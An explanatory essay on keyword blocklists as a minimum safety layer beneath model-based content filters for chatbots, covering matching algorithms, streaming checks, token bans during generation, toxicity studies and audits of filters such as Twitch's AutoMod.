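# Keyword blocklists as a floor beneath model-based safety filters

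## What a keyword blocklist is and what a floor would guarantee

A keyword blocklist is a fixed set of words, phrases or patterns that trigger an action when they appear in a text, such as deleting the text, masking the word or refusing to show the rest. Web forums and online games have used blocklists since the early internet, mostly against swearing. Companies that offer chatbots and other text generators use them too, usually alongside a model-based filter, a trained classifier or language model that judges whether a text breaks a policy. Engineers often defend the blocklist as a floor, meaning a minimum level of protection that holds even when the model-based filter fails. This defence assumes that abusive language can be distinguished from other language by its vocabulary.

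Microsoft's Azure documentation for developers includes the record of a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, that went through both a model-based filter and a blocklist. The filter rated the reply "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The developer's custom blocklist found a match, and the system cut the reply off. Nothing in the record suggests that the reply was abusive. In a neighbouring example, a blocklist with the identifier "pizza" stops a user's prompt.

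The blocklist check compares the characters in a reply with each entry on the list. A match counts whether the word appears in a threat, a dictionary definition or a food order. Matching rules vary (whole words, fragments, patterns), but none of them uses meaning. The model-based filter processes the whole text and computes a score for each category, using patterns learned in training. Surrounding words affect the score, so the same word can pass in one sentence and be flagged in another.

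Both checks in Microsoft's record are output filters, which check what a generative system has produced before the user sees it. An older edition of Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* gives code for each kind. The keyword version lowercases the reply and looks for each banned term in it. The other version sends the reply to a small language model with yes-or-no questions about whether it breaks the rules. Some companies train models specifically to check AI systems. These are called guard models, and Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known one.

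### Counting hits and misses

In a made-up example, a company collects 1,000 replies from its chatbot, and human reviewers judge 100 of them abusive. The company then runs both the keyword blocklist and the model-based filter on all 1,000 replies.

| | 100 abusive replies | 900 harmless replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist blocks | 40 | 18 |
| Model-based filter blocks | 85 | 27 |
| Blocklist blocks, model-based filter passes | 5 | 12 |

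Recall is the share of abusive texts that a filter catches. It is 40% for the blocklist and 85% for the model-based filter. Precision is the share of caught texts that are abusive. It is 69% for the blocklist (40 of 58) and 76% for the model-based filter (85 of 112). The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter wrongly catches. It is 2% for the blocklist (18 of 900) and 3% for the model-based filter.

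The bottom row, marginal recall, matters most to someone who already has a model-based filter and is deciding whether to add a blocklist. It is the share of abusive texts that the blocklist catches and the model-based filter misses, here 5%. If the company blocks a reply whenever either check flags it, recall rises from 85% to 90% and the false positive rate rises from 3% to 4.3%. Combining the checks this way can never lower recall or the false positive rate.

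Precision also depends on how common abuse is. If only one reply in 1,000 is abusive, which is a more natural guess for a chatbot trained to be polite, the same blocklist and matching rule would flag 40 of the 100 abusive replies in a sample of 100,000, along with about 2,000 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 69% to 2%.

### The floor claim

*Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from the software company Temporal, is a simple example of a floor. A large language model (LLM) sorts user-submitted text into "safe", "review" or "block". A hard rule then changes the verdict to "block" if the text contains a banned keyword or contact information, "regardless of what the LLM concluded". Temporal explains that people can manipulate language models with instructions hidden in the text, and that the models sometimes make things up. The rules are meant to handle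 clear-cut cases, leaving ambiguous ones to the model.

A floor would guarantee that, as long as the check runs, the system always blocks text containing a string that matches an entry on the list, whatever the model-based filter does. This guarantee is close to trivial, since it follows from the decision to block on every match, and it covers only strings.

A keyword blocklist can provide a guarantee about abuse only if abuse is lexically bounded, meaning that abusive texts contain listed words and harmless texts do not. I'll call the first condition coverage and the second purity.

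Coverage is the blocklist's recall in the table, and purity is its precision. A list can do well on one and badly on the other. A list holding a single vile slur might be very pure but cover almost nothing, while a list holding every word in the dictionary would cover all abuse but have almost no purity.

Coverage determines how much protection the floor guarantees. If the model-based filter breaks and passes everything, the blocklist still catches its own share of harmful replies, 40% in the invented example. Purity determines how many harmless replies the list blocks along with the harmful ones. Those 18 harmless replies stay blocked however good the model-based filter becomes, because a list hit overrides the model's decision. A company could instead send every list hit to the model for the final decision, which would let many of the harmless replies through. But the list would then block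 a reply only when the model also flagged it, so it would no longer guarantee a minimum level of protection.

Calling the 40% recall a guarantee also overstates it. The guarantee about strings holds for any possible text, whereas recall is an average over one collection of texts, and people can change how they write to get past a filter.

Neither coverage nor purity can be assumed. The current edition of Anthropic's *Content moderation* starts from sample comments that include a counterexample to each. A film fan writes that the main actor "really killed it", which is a violent word in a harmless comment. Another user writes "I am coming after you and your family", a threat made entirely of ordinary words. A list does work on Microsoft's example, where the sample blocklist contains "bleed" and the sample text is a threat to beat somebody until they bleed. But the same entry would match a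 first-aid answer about what to do if you bleed. These made-up examples show only that exceptions exist. The strength of the floor depends on how common they are, which has to be measured.

### Where the common lists came from

The best-known English blocklist, Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, was made to filter suggestions from the stock-image company's search box and recommendation engine, not to catalog abusive words. The company's test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls its choices subjective and a best guess, since the answer varies with culture and language. The collection covers 28 languages and regional varieties, including Klingon, and the company invites people to add words.

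That is a sensible test for autocompletion. If the search box fails to suggest "sex", a user can still type the word, so a false positive does little harm. False positives matter more when the same list is used to delete whole documents. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Google researchers removed every web page containing any word on the list to get a large body of clean English for training T5, a language model. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that this step disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, and recommended against using blocklists to build such datasets. They also disputed both halves of the assumption behind the floor, arguing that hateful writing need not contain negative keywords and that a word's offensiveness depends on who says it. The list is still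 used for comparison. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of data filters and guard models, includes it as a filter that removes text without regard to context.

A word's presence on a "bad words" list may mean that it is hostile, rude on television, or merely awkward as a search suggestion. IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators on social networks, keeps a directory that includes a list of slurs from the social network Bluesky, the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom's guide to public attitudes about offensive language on television and radio, and a collection of words for which Google's instant search gave no suggestions. The directory also includes a list by the programmer Darius Kazemi, whose word filter is for text-generating bots. Kazemi's list has slurs and some insults such as "idiot" but leaves out much ordinary swearing, because vulgarity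 as such didn't bother him.

Fear of embarrassment seems to have shaped some lists for AI systems as well. NYU's *Banned* reports on 1,170 words that GitHub blocked in Copilot, its code-writing assistant. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the NYU researcher who examined the list, called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to shield users.

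Slur lexicons come closer to what a floor against abuse needs. A lexicon is a word list compiled to mark a kind of language, whether or not anyone uses it for blocking. Hatebase was probably the most ambitious one for hate speech. The Sentinel Project, a group that works to prevent genocide, launched it in 2013 with a partner, hoping that patterns in hate speech would help predict regional violence. According to Hatebase's *The Platform*, its vocabulary covered nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class, and its data spanned more than 95 languages and 175 countries. Asked how useful a vocabulary could be when hate speech depends more on context, its makers called vocabulary "low-hanging fruit" and said they hoped to broaden their focus over time.

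Hatebase retired in 2022, deleted its user data and deprecated the interface that let other programs query it. Its website stayed up as a browsable archive. Nobody maintains Hatebase now, though the 2026 audit still tests a filter that carries its name. A slur lexicon frozen in 2022 can't contain slurs coined later. Other lists also have trouble with age. *Negative words can be harmful*, a researcher's note introducing a replacement list, says that many of them contain outdated terms.

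### The case for lists

The main advantage of a blocklist over a model is predictability. The same text always gets the same result, and a developer can work out that result in advance by reading the list and the matching rule. A guard model isn't predictable in this way. *OneShield* (2025), an IBM paper on protective software for language models, objects that Llama Guard gives no guaranteed reliability, because each verdict depends on the model's grasp of the categories and its accuracy. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists blocklists among "simple deterministic measures" against known threats such as prohibited terms, and recommends combining them with model-based classifiers, since a single safeguard is unlikely to be enough.

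Lists are also fast. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that many guard models that write out their verdicts as text, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, respond substantially more slowly than small classifiers, and looking up words in a list takes less computation than either. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, describes a "rapid keyword engine" for slurs, personal data and known attack strings that is used alongside three trained classifiers. Azure's content-safety service can be set to stop the analysis as soon as a listed term turns up, so the model doesn't run on those texts.

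A blocklist is cheaper to run than a model, but for many companies the difference is no longer a reason to do without the model. In its guide, Anthropic estimates that checking a billion posts a month, at 100 characters each, would cost $3,610 with its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 ($3.61 per million posts) and $180,500 with the larger Claude Opus 5. These figures are too low for the guide's own set-up because they count only the posts, while the sample prompt adds instructions and a list of categories several times longer than a 100-character post. Putting many posts into one prompt would spread that extra cost.

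Lists are also easy to inspect for anyone who has them in readable form. When a term matches, Microsoft's service returns the name of the list and the matching entry, so a moderator can tell a user which word caused the block. GitHub stored Copilot's list as hashes (codes computed from the words), which made it much harder for outsiders to check.

Finally, a developer can change a blocklist quickly, which is useful when a new insult or a leaked name starts to spread. Microsoft says a new term usually takes effect within five minutes. A language model that works from a written policy is also quick to change. In Anthropic's guide, adding definitions to the categories made the model flag "It is a great time to invest in gold!", which it had passed before. But rewording a model's instructions can change its output for any text, and the developer has to test to find out which, while a new blocklist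 entry affects only the texts that match it.

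## How a blocklist checks generated text

A blocklist check usually has four steps. The program first normalises the text by converting it to a standard form, most often lowercase. Stronger normalisation can also undo some disguised spellings. The program then splits the text into words, compares them with the list, and acts on any match.

Every step can cause mistakes. Lowercasing lets an entry match a word at the start of a sentence, but it also removes the difference between an insult and a name. In 2004 school computers in Britain blocked emails about the pantomime *Dick Whittington*. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's account of a translation system for 200 languages, lists lowercasing as an open problem for its word-list detector. Splitting text into words is easy in English, where spaces separate them, but not in every language. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation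 at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used word lists to look for insults in translations, and had to drop 27 languages, including Thai, Hindi and Tamil, because splitting at spaces and punctuation didn't separate the words. In the last step, some filters replace a listed word with a milder one, and one that replaced "ass" with "butt" turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

### Parts of words and whole words

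The simplest matching rule, substring matching, looks for a listed string anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. In April 1996 the profanity filter of AOL, then a large internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Such errors, now called the Scunthorpe problem, still occur. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium renamed the god Shub-Niggurath in its upcoming products, mainly because automatic filters kept finding a racial slur in the name.

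Whole-word matching avoids most of these errors. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues counted an entry only if spaces, punctuation or the ends of the sentence surrounded it, so "ass" didn't match "bass" or "assistant". Harmless text is still flagged when it contains a listed string as a complete word. In 2018 a customer used the website of Publix, an American supermarket chain, to order a cake with the Latin honour "summa cum laude" on it, and the cake arrived reading "Summa --- Laude".

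Whole-word matching also misses related forms. An entry for "idiot" doesn't match "idiots" or "idiotic", so the list has to include those too, and languages with many word endings need much longer lists. Substring matching therefore tends to catch more of the intended text, but a larger share of its matches are harmless. Some developers keep substring matching and add a second list of exceptions. The New Zealand town of Whakatāne did something similar in 2008, after the filter on its free wireless service, which matched words by sound, blocked searches for the town's name because "whak" resembled a swear word.

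### Searching for thousands of terms at once

The standard way to check text against a blocklist is the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975. It finds every term on the list in a single pass through the text. A program that searched separately for each of the 403 entries on Shutterstock's English list would read every reply 403 times.

A blocklist might contain three terms, "scam", "camp" and "amps". Before reading any text, the program arranges the terms as a tree of letters, with one branch for each term. Terms that begin with the same letters would share the start of a branch. As the program reads the text, it keeps track of only the longest run of letters, ending at the current one, that begins a listed term. If the next letter continues that run, the program moves one step along the branch. If not, it falls back to the next-longest run that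 still begins a term. The program works out these fallbacks in advance for every point in the tree.

Here is what happens with the word "scamps":

| Letter read | Longest run that begins a term | Term found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s | s | |
| c | sc | |
| a | sca | |
| m | scam | scam |
| p | camp | camp |
| s | amps | amps |

No term continues "scam" with "p", so the program falls back to "cam", the start of "camp", and adds the "p" there. At the next letter, it falls back to "amp" and adds that letter. It finds three overlapping terms in six letters without rereading any text.

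Each letter makes the remembered run at most one letter longer, and each fallback makes it at least one letter shorter, so there can't be more fallbacks than letters. The program therefore takes at most about two steps per letter on average, whether the list has three terms or 30,000. A longer list uses more memory and produces more matches to record, but it doesn't raise that limit.

All three matches in "scamps" are also Scunthorpe errors. Whole-word matching checks the characters on either side of each match and rejects all three here. If a list contains only single words, a simpler method is to look up each word of the text in an index. Aho-Corasick also handles phrases and languages written without spaces.

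### Checking text as it streams

Chatbots usually show an answer in small chunks while the model is still writing it, so a listed term can be split between two chunks. If one chunk ends in "sc" and the next begins with "am", neither contains "scam". The program has to carry its place in the search from one chunk to the next. This is easy with Aho-Corasick because its place is just the run of letters it has matched so far.

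A filter cannot take back words the user has already read. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the choice this creates for filters that judge complete answers. If the system shows text immediately, harmful passages reach the user before the filter can withdraw them. If it holds the text until the answer is complete, the user has to wait.

A blocklist needs a much shorter delay. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a system that checks each chunk before sending it and withholds the one that completes a match. The user might still see the "sc" of "scam" from an earlier chunk. To hide the whole term, the system also has to hold back any letters that could begin a term, and the remembered run shows exactly which letters those are. After "this is a sca", the system can release everything except "sca". If the longest term has 12 letters, the system never has to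 hold back more than 11.

Whole-word matching adds a complication because a chunk may end partway through a word. A chunk ending in "cat" could contain the whole word or the beginning of "cats". Frost's system treats the end of the text so far as the end of a word and blocks if that completes a match, even though the next letter might have shown that the word was longer. Waiting for one more character would avoid this mistake with almost no delay.

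Some blocklists also contain patterns, such as one word followed by another anywhere on the same line. Frost shows that keeping a fixed amount of earlier text is not enough to catch these, because the gap between the two words can always be longer. One solution is to search the whole answer again whenever a chunk arrives, but the work then grows with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 16,384 characters arriving eight at a time, the program would read about 16.8 million characters. In Frost's test this took 770 milliseconds, against 38 for a program that saves its place between chunks. With chunks of 512 characters, searching again was faster (12 milliseconds against 29) because it used a standard search routine that does each step very quickly. Frost founded the company that makes the system and ran the tests on one machine, but even the slowest time is small compared with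 the time a model needs to write an answer that long.

Streaming is harder for model-based filters because they have to judge an answer before it is complete. *SentGuard* (2026) holds text in a buffer and checks it one sentence at a time. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a model to forecast how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* saw, on average, the first 18% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes) and performed nearly as well as filters that read complete answers.

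A blocklist match stays valid whatever text comes after it. But when text is streamed, the blocklist can block only the listed word and what follows it. If the only slur in a hostile paragraph is in the last sentence, the user has already read the rest by the time the list matches.

### Why long answers are stopped more often

Suppose that a listed word turns up harmlessly once in every 20,000 words a chatbot writes. The chance that a given word is not one of these is 1 − 1/20,000. The chance that an answer of *n* words contains at least one is

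1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^*n*

The chance of at least one false match is about 1.5% for an answer of 300 words, 9.5% for 2,000 words and 39% for 10,000 words. If the system stops an answer at the first match, it will stop long answers far more often than short ones, even when they are equally harmless.

A blocklist's false positive rate therefore means little unless you know how long the texts were. In the made-up example with 900 harmless replies, the list wrongly blocked 2%. If the list makes one harmless match per 20,000 words, that is the rate for replies of about 400 words. The same list would wrongly block nearly a tenth of 2,000-word replies.

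The formula assumes that harmless matches occur at random, but in practice they cluster. An answer about breast cancer might contain the word "breast" thirty times, while an answer about tax law doesn't contain it at all. For the same total number of matches, clustering means the system stops fewer answers, but those answers are mostly about a few subjects.

A blocklist gets another chance to make a mistake with every word of an answer. A model-based filter that judges each sentence separately also gets more chances as the answer grows, but one that judges the whole answer once does not. Unlike model-based filters, blocklists can't use the extra context in a longer answer.

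### Banning words during generation

A developer can also prevent the model from writing listed words, so that no answer has to be cut off or recalled. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. To ban a token, the program sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The other probabilities grow so that they still add up to one.

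A blocklist is difficult to apply because it contains words while the model chooses tokens, and one word can correspond to several tokens. Many vocabularies attach a special prefix to tokens at the start of a word. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), which tests models by blocking their preferred next word, uses this prefix to find where words begin. The same letters without the prefix are a different token, as are capitalised forms, so banning one token leaves the others available.

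The model can also build a banned word from different pieces than the ones the blocklist bans. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in MinTox, a method for keeping insults out of translations. MinTox banned the Catalan word "porqueria" (roughly, "filth") as the sequence por + quer + ia, but the model wrote it as por + qu + eria, so the ban failed in all 17 translations that had contained the word.

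Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, convert each sentence to its standard split into tokens before checking it, so a banned word counts as the same word however it was originally split.

A blocklist can also ban too much, because a token that begins a banned word usually begins many harmless words as well. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) measured this using 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain other words. One method banned every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or formed the beginning of one. It removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145. On one card the forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", an exclamation. The method treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden words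 and removed 2,171 tokens, including the ones for "permitting" and "larghezza" ("width").

Their alternative lets the model write freely and checks each word once it is complete. If the word is forbidden, the program goes back to where the word began, blocks the token that started it at that position only, and lets the model try again. With Google's small Gemma 3 model, this method produced no forbidden words and left "per" and "la" available. Going back takes some computing time, and a streaming system must hold back the current word until the check is done.

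Asking the model to avoid the words is simpler but less reliable. When Candussio and colleagues put the forbidden words in the instructions, Gemma 3 used one of them in 2.6% of its descriptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so in 16% with reasoning off and 1% with reasoning on. When the beginnings of words were banned instead, the rate was zero for both models.

Banning words doesn't always make the writing worse. When models described a target word in Italian, people guessed it from 38% of the descriptions written under a ban, against 23% of those written with only instructions to avoid certain words, perhaps because the instructions made the models vague. However, about 6% of the descriptions written under a ban switched to another language, which never happened with instructions alone.

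*Antislop* (2025), a method for removing overused phrases from models' writing, includes a soft ban that lets a listed word through when there is no good alternative. In its example, a story has reached "The art of", and the model gives the listed word "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next choice, "Mural", only 0.0005, so the program allows "Tapestry". This exception is sensible for improving style, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety floor, because a banned word would get through exactly when the model most strongly favored it.

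### How much word bans reduce toxicity

The best-known early test is in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half and used the first halves as prompts for language models. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, then scored them. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

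Gehman and colleagues set GPT-2's probability of generating any word on Shutterstock's list to zero. The toxic rate fell from 88% to 81% for toxic prompts, from 48% to 43% for other prompts, and from 33% to 27% with no prompt. Two other methods lowered the rate for toxic prompts much further. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text brought it down to 59%, and using a classifier to steer the model as it wrote brought it down to 49%. Steering took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

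Judging each prompt by the worst of its 25 attempts makes the effect look smaller than it was. If all toxic prompts had been equally risky, a fall from 88% to 81% would mean the chance of a toxic result in a single attempt fell from about 8% to about 6%, which is still a modest drop for a ban on every listed word.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) steered Meta's Llama-2 away from toxic text using patterns in the model's internal representations. They tested it on prompts chosen because they reliably lead models to write toxic text. At the strongest steering setting, also banning the 403 entries on Shutterstock's English list reduced the toxic rate from 44.7% to 8.0%.

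The ban also made the text less natural, raising its perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here a larger version of Llama-2. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the larger model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Even at the weakest steering setting, perplexity rose from 5.7 to 14.2, so most of the increase came from the ban rather than the steering.

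Ahmed and colleagues found that a word ban barely raised perplexity in Llama-3, a later Meta model. Across all the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, perplexity went from 14.45 to 14.50, and the toxic rate fell from 14.3% to 12.5%. The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Most of Ahmed and colleagues' prompts were harmless, so the ban seldom blocked anything. Ko and colleagues' prompts were full of swearing, and it is unusual to continue such text without swearing, so some of the extra perplexity may reflect a change of tone instead of incoherent writing.

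| Model and prompts | Toxic rate without ban | Toxic rate with ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, non-toxic prompts | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-2, toxic prompts | 88% | 81% |
| Llama-2 with weak steering, hardest prompts | 94.2% | 49.5% |
| Llama-2 with strong steering, hardest prompts | 44.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3, all prompts | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3, toxic prompts | 38.3% | 32.4% |

Ahmed and colleagues also explain that a ban can leave hostility in place because it acts only at the last moment. Once a model has written "He's full of", blocking the next word doesn't change the direction of the sentence. Their own method starts from a complete sentence, looks for similar sentences that contain no banned word, and favours those to which the model assigns high probability. In their illustration, the insult becomes "He's full time employed". With the same list, the toxic rate for toxic prompts was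 28.0% using this method, compared with 32.4% using the ordinary ban.

### Does the scorer just count swear words?

All of these toxic rates come from Perspective API, and Gehman and colleagues warn that such toxicity detectors rely too much on swear words and slurs. If the scorer reacts to the same words the ban removes, the score will fall whether or not the text becomes less hostile.

Ko and colleagues' results suggest that this accounts for a good part of their gain. Perspective gives separate scores for different kinds of toxicity. After the strongest steering and before any ban, the probability was 0.38 for profanity and 0.18 for insults, but only about 0.02 for threats and for attacks on identity, so the ban was left with mostly swearing to remove. One of their examples of a remaining failure is a complaint about automated phone lines. The prompt ends with voices that "don't give a",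 and the model supplies "shit", then calls for a change in our relationship with technology. Perspective rated this as toxic. Ko and colleagues point out that a word filter would prevent failures caused by a single curse word. In cases like this one, the filter would lower the toxic rate without preventing any abuse.

Human ratings give a more reliable answer, though not for word bans specifically. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced toxicity by filtering training data, rejecting outputs that a classifier scored as toxic, and steering generation. Human raters agreed that the text became less toxic. But after the strongest measures, the raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were harmless. In one heavily filtered model, 30% of the continuations that Perspective called toxic contained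 the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues also noticed that cutting text off after 20 tokens can leave "ass" as a fragment of a longer word and trigger Perspective, which is a Scunthorpe error in the measurement.

The scorer can also miss hostility in ordinary words, and a ban pushes a model towards those words. So the reductions in the table are reasonable evidence that bans remove listed words and reduce the scores that come from them, but weaker evidence that bans reduce abuse. Ko and colleagues call word filtering inadequate, partly because a model can write biased statements in neutral words.

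### Catching insults that translation adds

Word lists have had a more promising use in machine translation, where the program can compare the output with a source text. Translation systems sometimes insert an insult that wasn't there. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, whose 2022 study covered 164 languages, call this added toxicity. In one of their examples, "Hi! I'm a gangly child" became a Catalan sentence in which the child is a "malparit", or bastard. They translated about 473,000 English sentences describing many kinds of people. None of the English sentences contained a listed word, but 0% to 5% of the translations did, depending on the language.

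MinTox uses this comparison to decide when to ban a word:

1. Translate the sentence normally.
2. Check the translation against the word list for that language. If nothing matches, keep it.
3. If something matches, check the source. If the source also contains a listed word, keep the translation, since the insult may belong there.
4. If the source is clean, ban the word that matched and translate again.

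MinTox keeps a faithful translation of an insult, which an ordinary blocklist would block. On a general set of test sentences, it reduced the share of translations containing a listed word from 0.592% to 0.033%, while translation quality fell slightly, from 17.96 to 17.29 on a standard measure. *Seamless* (2023), Meta's report on a family of speech translation systems, describes MinTox as part of the system.

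These percentages come from ETOX, the same word-list detector that triggers the ban, so some of the fall is automatic. For a better test, native speakers read the translations that ETOX had originally flagged. The number with a real toxic word fell from 231 to 21 in Catalan and from 826 to 59 in Spanish. The ban sometimes corrected the meaning too. In "I'm currently a plump father", the model first translated "plump" as "estúpid", then as "robust" on the second attempt. In other cases the model replaced one insult with another that the list didn't contain, so the translation passed the check while still being insulting. A grandmother described as "idiot" became "burra", another word for stupid, and 16 of the Spanish translations used "burro" in the same way.

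The ban also works only at the stage where developers apply it. MinTox removed at least 83% of added toxicity when the system produced text, but at most 54% when it then turned that text into speech. The later stages have no ban, and the speech recogniser that transcribes the output for scoring can add errors.

The share of a list's matches that are false alarms also depends heavily on the text. Among sentences about people, where mistranslated descriptions often turn into insults, only 30 of 856 Spanish matches and 1 of 232 Catalan matches were false alarms. On more formal sentences, reviewers for *SeamlessM4T* (2023), an earlier report on Meta's speech system, judged 80–84% of matches in translations out of English to be false alarms. These came from word-splitting errors and from list entries that are offensive only in some contexts. The languages differed as well, but the false alarm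 rate was probably higher mainly because real insults were much rarer, as in the earlier chatbot example.

Language coverage is a weaker argument for word lists than it was in 2022, when Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues could defend them on the grounds that trained classifiers existed for only a few languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes OmniTOX, a trained toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages, eight times as many as ETOX covers. OmniTOX ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one about 86% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the best earlier detector. When trained only on English and Spanish, it scored 82% across 30 languages.

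## How much abuse contains no listed word

A blocklist's coverage depends on how much abuse is explicit, using slurs or profanity, rather than implicit, expressing hostility in ordinary words. "I haven't had an intelligent conversation with a woman in my whole life" is implicit abuse. All its words are common and harmless, so adding any of them to a blocklist would block a lot of ordinary text.

### Kinds of implicit abuse

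*Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) sorts implicit abuse into types. Many posts rely on a stereotype. Some stereotypes sound like praise, such as the claim that a certain ethnic group is good at making money. Others don't name the group, as in "Get back in the kitchen," which insults women but would make no sense as an insult to most other groups.

Some abuse only implies the insult. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel et al., 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The sentence doesn't state that women are less qualified, but most listeners will infer it.

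Dehumanising language describes people as if they were animals, objects or diseases. A writer can do this openly, by calling a group monkeys, or through a verb alone. Wiegand and colleagues found posts in which people "waddle" around the streets or "mushroom out of the ground". A blocklist that included "waddle" would mostly catch harmless text about ducks and toddlers. Comparisons such as "You sing like a dying bird" and understatements such as "I'm not excited about your existence" also contain no word that a blocklist could usefully include.

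To see how common each type was, the researchers read 2,500 abusive posts that contained no word from a lexicon of abusive words, 500 from each of five datasets. About 15% depicted a group as criminals or wrongdoers, 12% used other stereotypes and 9% were jokes. Only 2% were dehumanising and 0.4% were comparisons. Another 17% needed general knowledge to understand, and 24% did not fit any type, often because the abuse depended on a link or a picture. Almost all the jokes came from one dataset, whose posts came partly from forums for offensive jokes, so these shares depend heavily on the choice of datasets.

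### How researchers built the datasets

That dataset is the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which Sap and colleagues built from 44,671 posts from Reddit, three earlier Twitter datasets and several hate communities. Three crowd workers judged whether each post was offensive and whether it targeted a group. If it did, they wrote the stereotype it implied. SBIC contains explicit and implicit abuse, as well as many harmless posts.

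The Implicit Hate Corpus deliberately leaves out most explicit abuse. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues started with 4.7 million tweets from American hate groups and kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets that a classifier flagged as offensive, followed by every tweet containing an entry from Hatebase or NoSwear, a list of swear words. Crowd workers read a sample of the remaining tweets and labelled 4,909 as implicit hate. One example is "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which is hostile only if the reader knows that the group accuses Disney of hiring foreigners.

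The workers also labelled 933 tweets as explicit hate, though none contained a word from either list. Because no list is complete, blocklists miss some explicit abuse too.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) presents 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by OpenAI's GPT-3. Half are toxic, and 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or swear word. The researchers gave GPT-3 several hateful or neutral sentences about a group, and it continued with another of the same kind. For about 14,000 statements, they also steered it towards wording that a toxicity classifier would misjudge. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech. A blocklist on a chatbot's output would miss almost all hostile statements written in this style.

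In a fourth dataset, DynaHate, trained annotators wrote about 41,000 entries over four rounds, trying to fool a hate speech classifier. About 54% of the entries are hateful.

These datasets can show whether a filter recognises implicit abuse, but not how much of the abuse on a website is implicit. A Hatebase blocklist would catch almost nothing in the Implicit Hate Corpus because ElSherief and colleagues had removed everything it could match.

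### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) used all four datasets to test AutoMod, a filter that millions of people encounter in viewer chats on the live-streaming service Twitch. AutoMod holds suspicious messages for a moderator to approve or reject. Streamers can set its strictness from 0 to 4 for several categories and add their own blocklist.

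Shukla and colleagues considered 43 large platforms and chose Twitch's AutoMod partly because Twitch describes it as machine learning. They didn't want to test a plain blocklist, since that would show only how complete the list was.

The team opened streams that only they could see, so nobody else had to read the messages. One bot posted messages to the chat and a second recorded the ones that appeared. A third received Twitch's notices about messages AutoMod held back, which included the category and the words that triggered the hold. From December 2024 to January 2025, the bots sent about 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from the four datasets. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team had to create 30 accounts.

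With all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters at the maximum setting, the results were:

| Dataset | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% | 54% |
| SBIC | 19% | 9% | 42% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% | 70% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% | 56% |

AutoMod's recall was highest on DynaHate, but it also blocked 41% of the harmless messages in that dataset, so it did no better than a filter that blocked messages at random. Nearly 73% of the harmless messages it blocked there contained profanity.

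The SBIC result needs two qualifications. Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had called it offensive, so the "harmless" posts AutoMod blocked included some that at least one annotator had called offensive. SBIC's annotators also marked posts that were offensive for any reason, while Shukla and colleagues switched on only the filters for discrimination. When they tested each filter only on posts attacking the groups it is meant to protect, recall on SBIC was still between 17% and 32%.

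The overall recall of 22% is an average over this mixture of datasets, not an estimate for Twitch's chat. Judging by the datasets' sizes, about three quarters of the hateful messages that AutoMod caught came from DynaHate. Overall recall would have been lower with more of ToxiGen and less of DynaHate.

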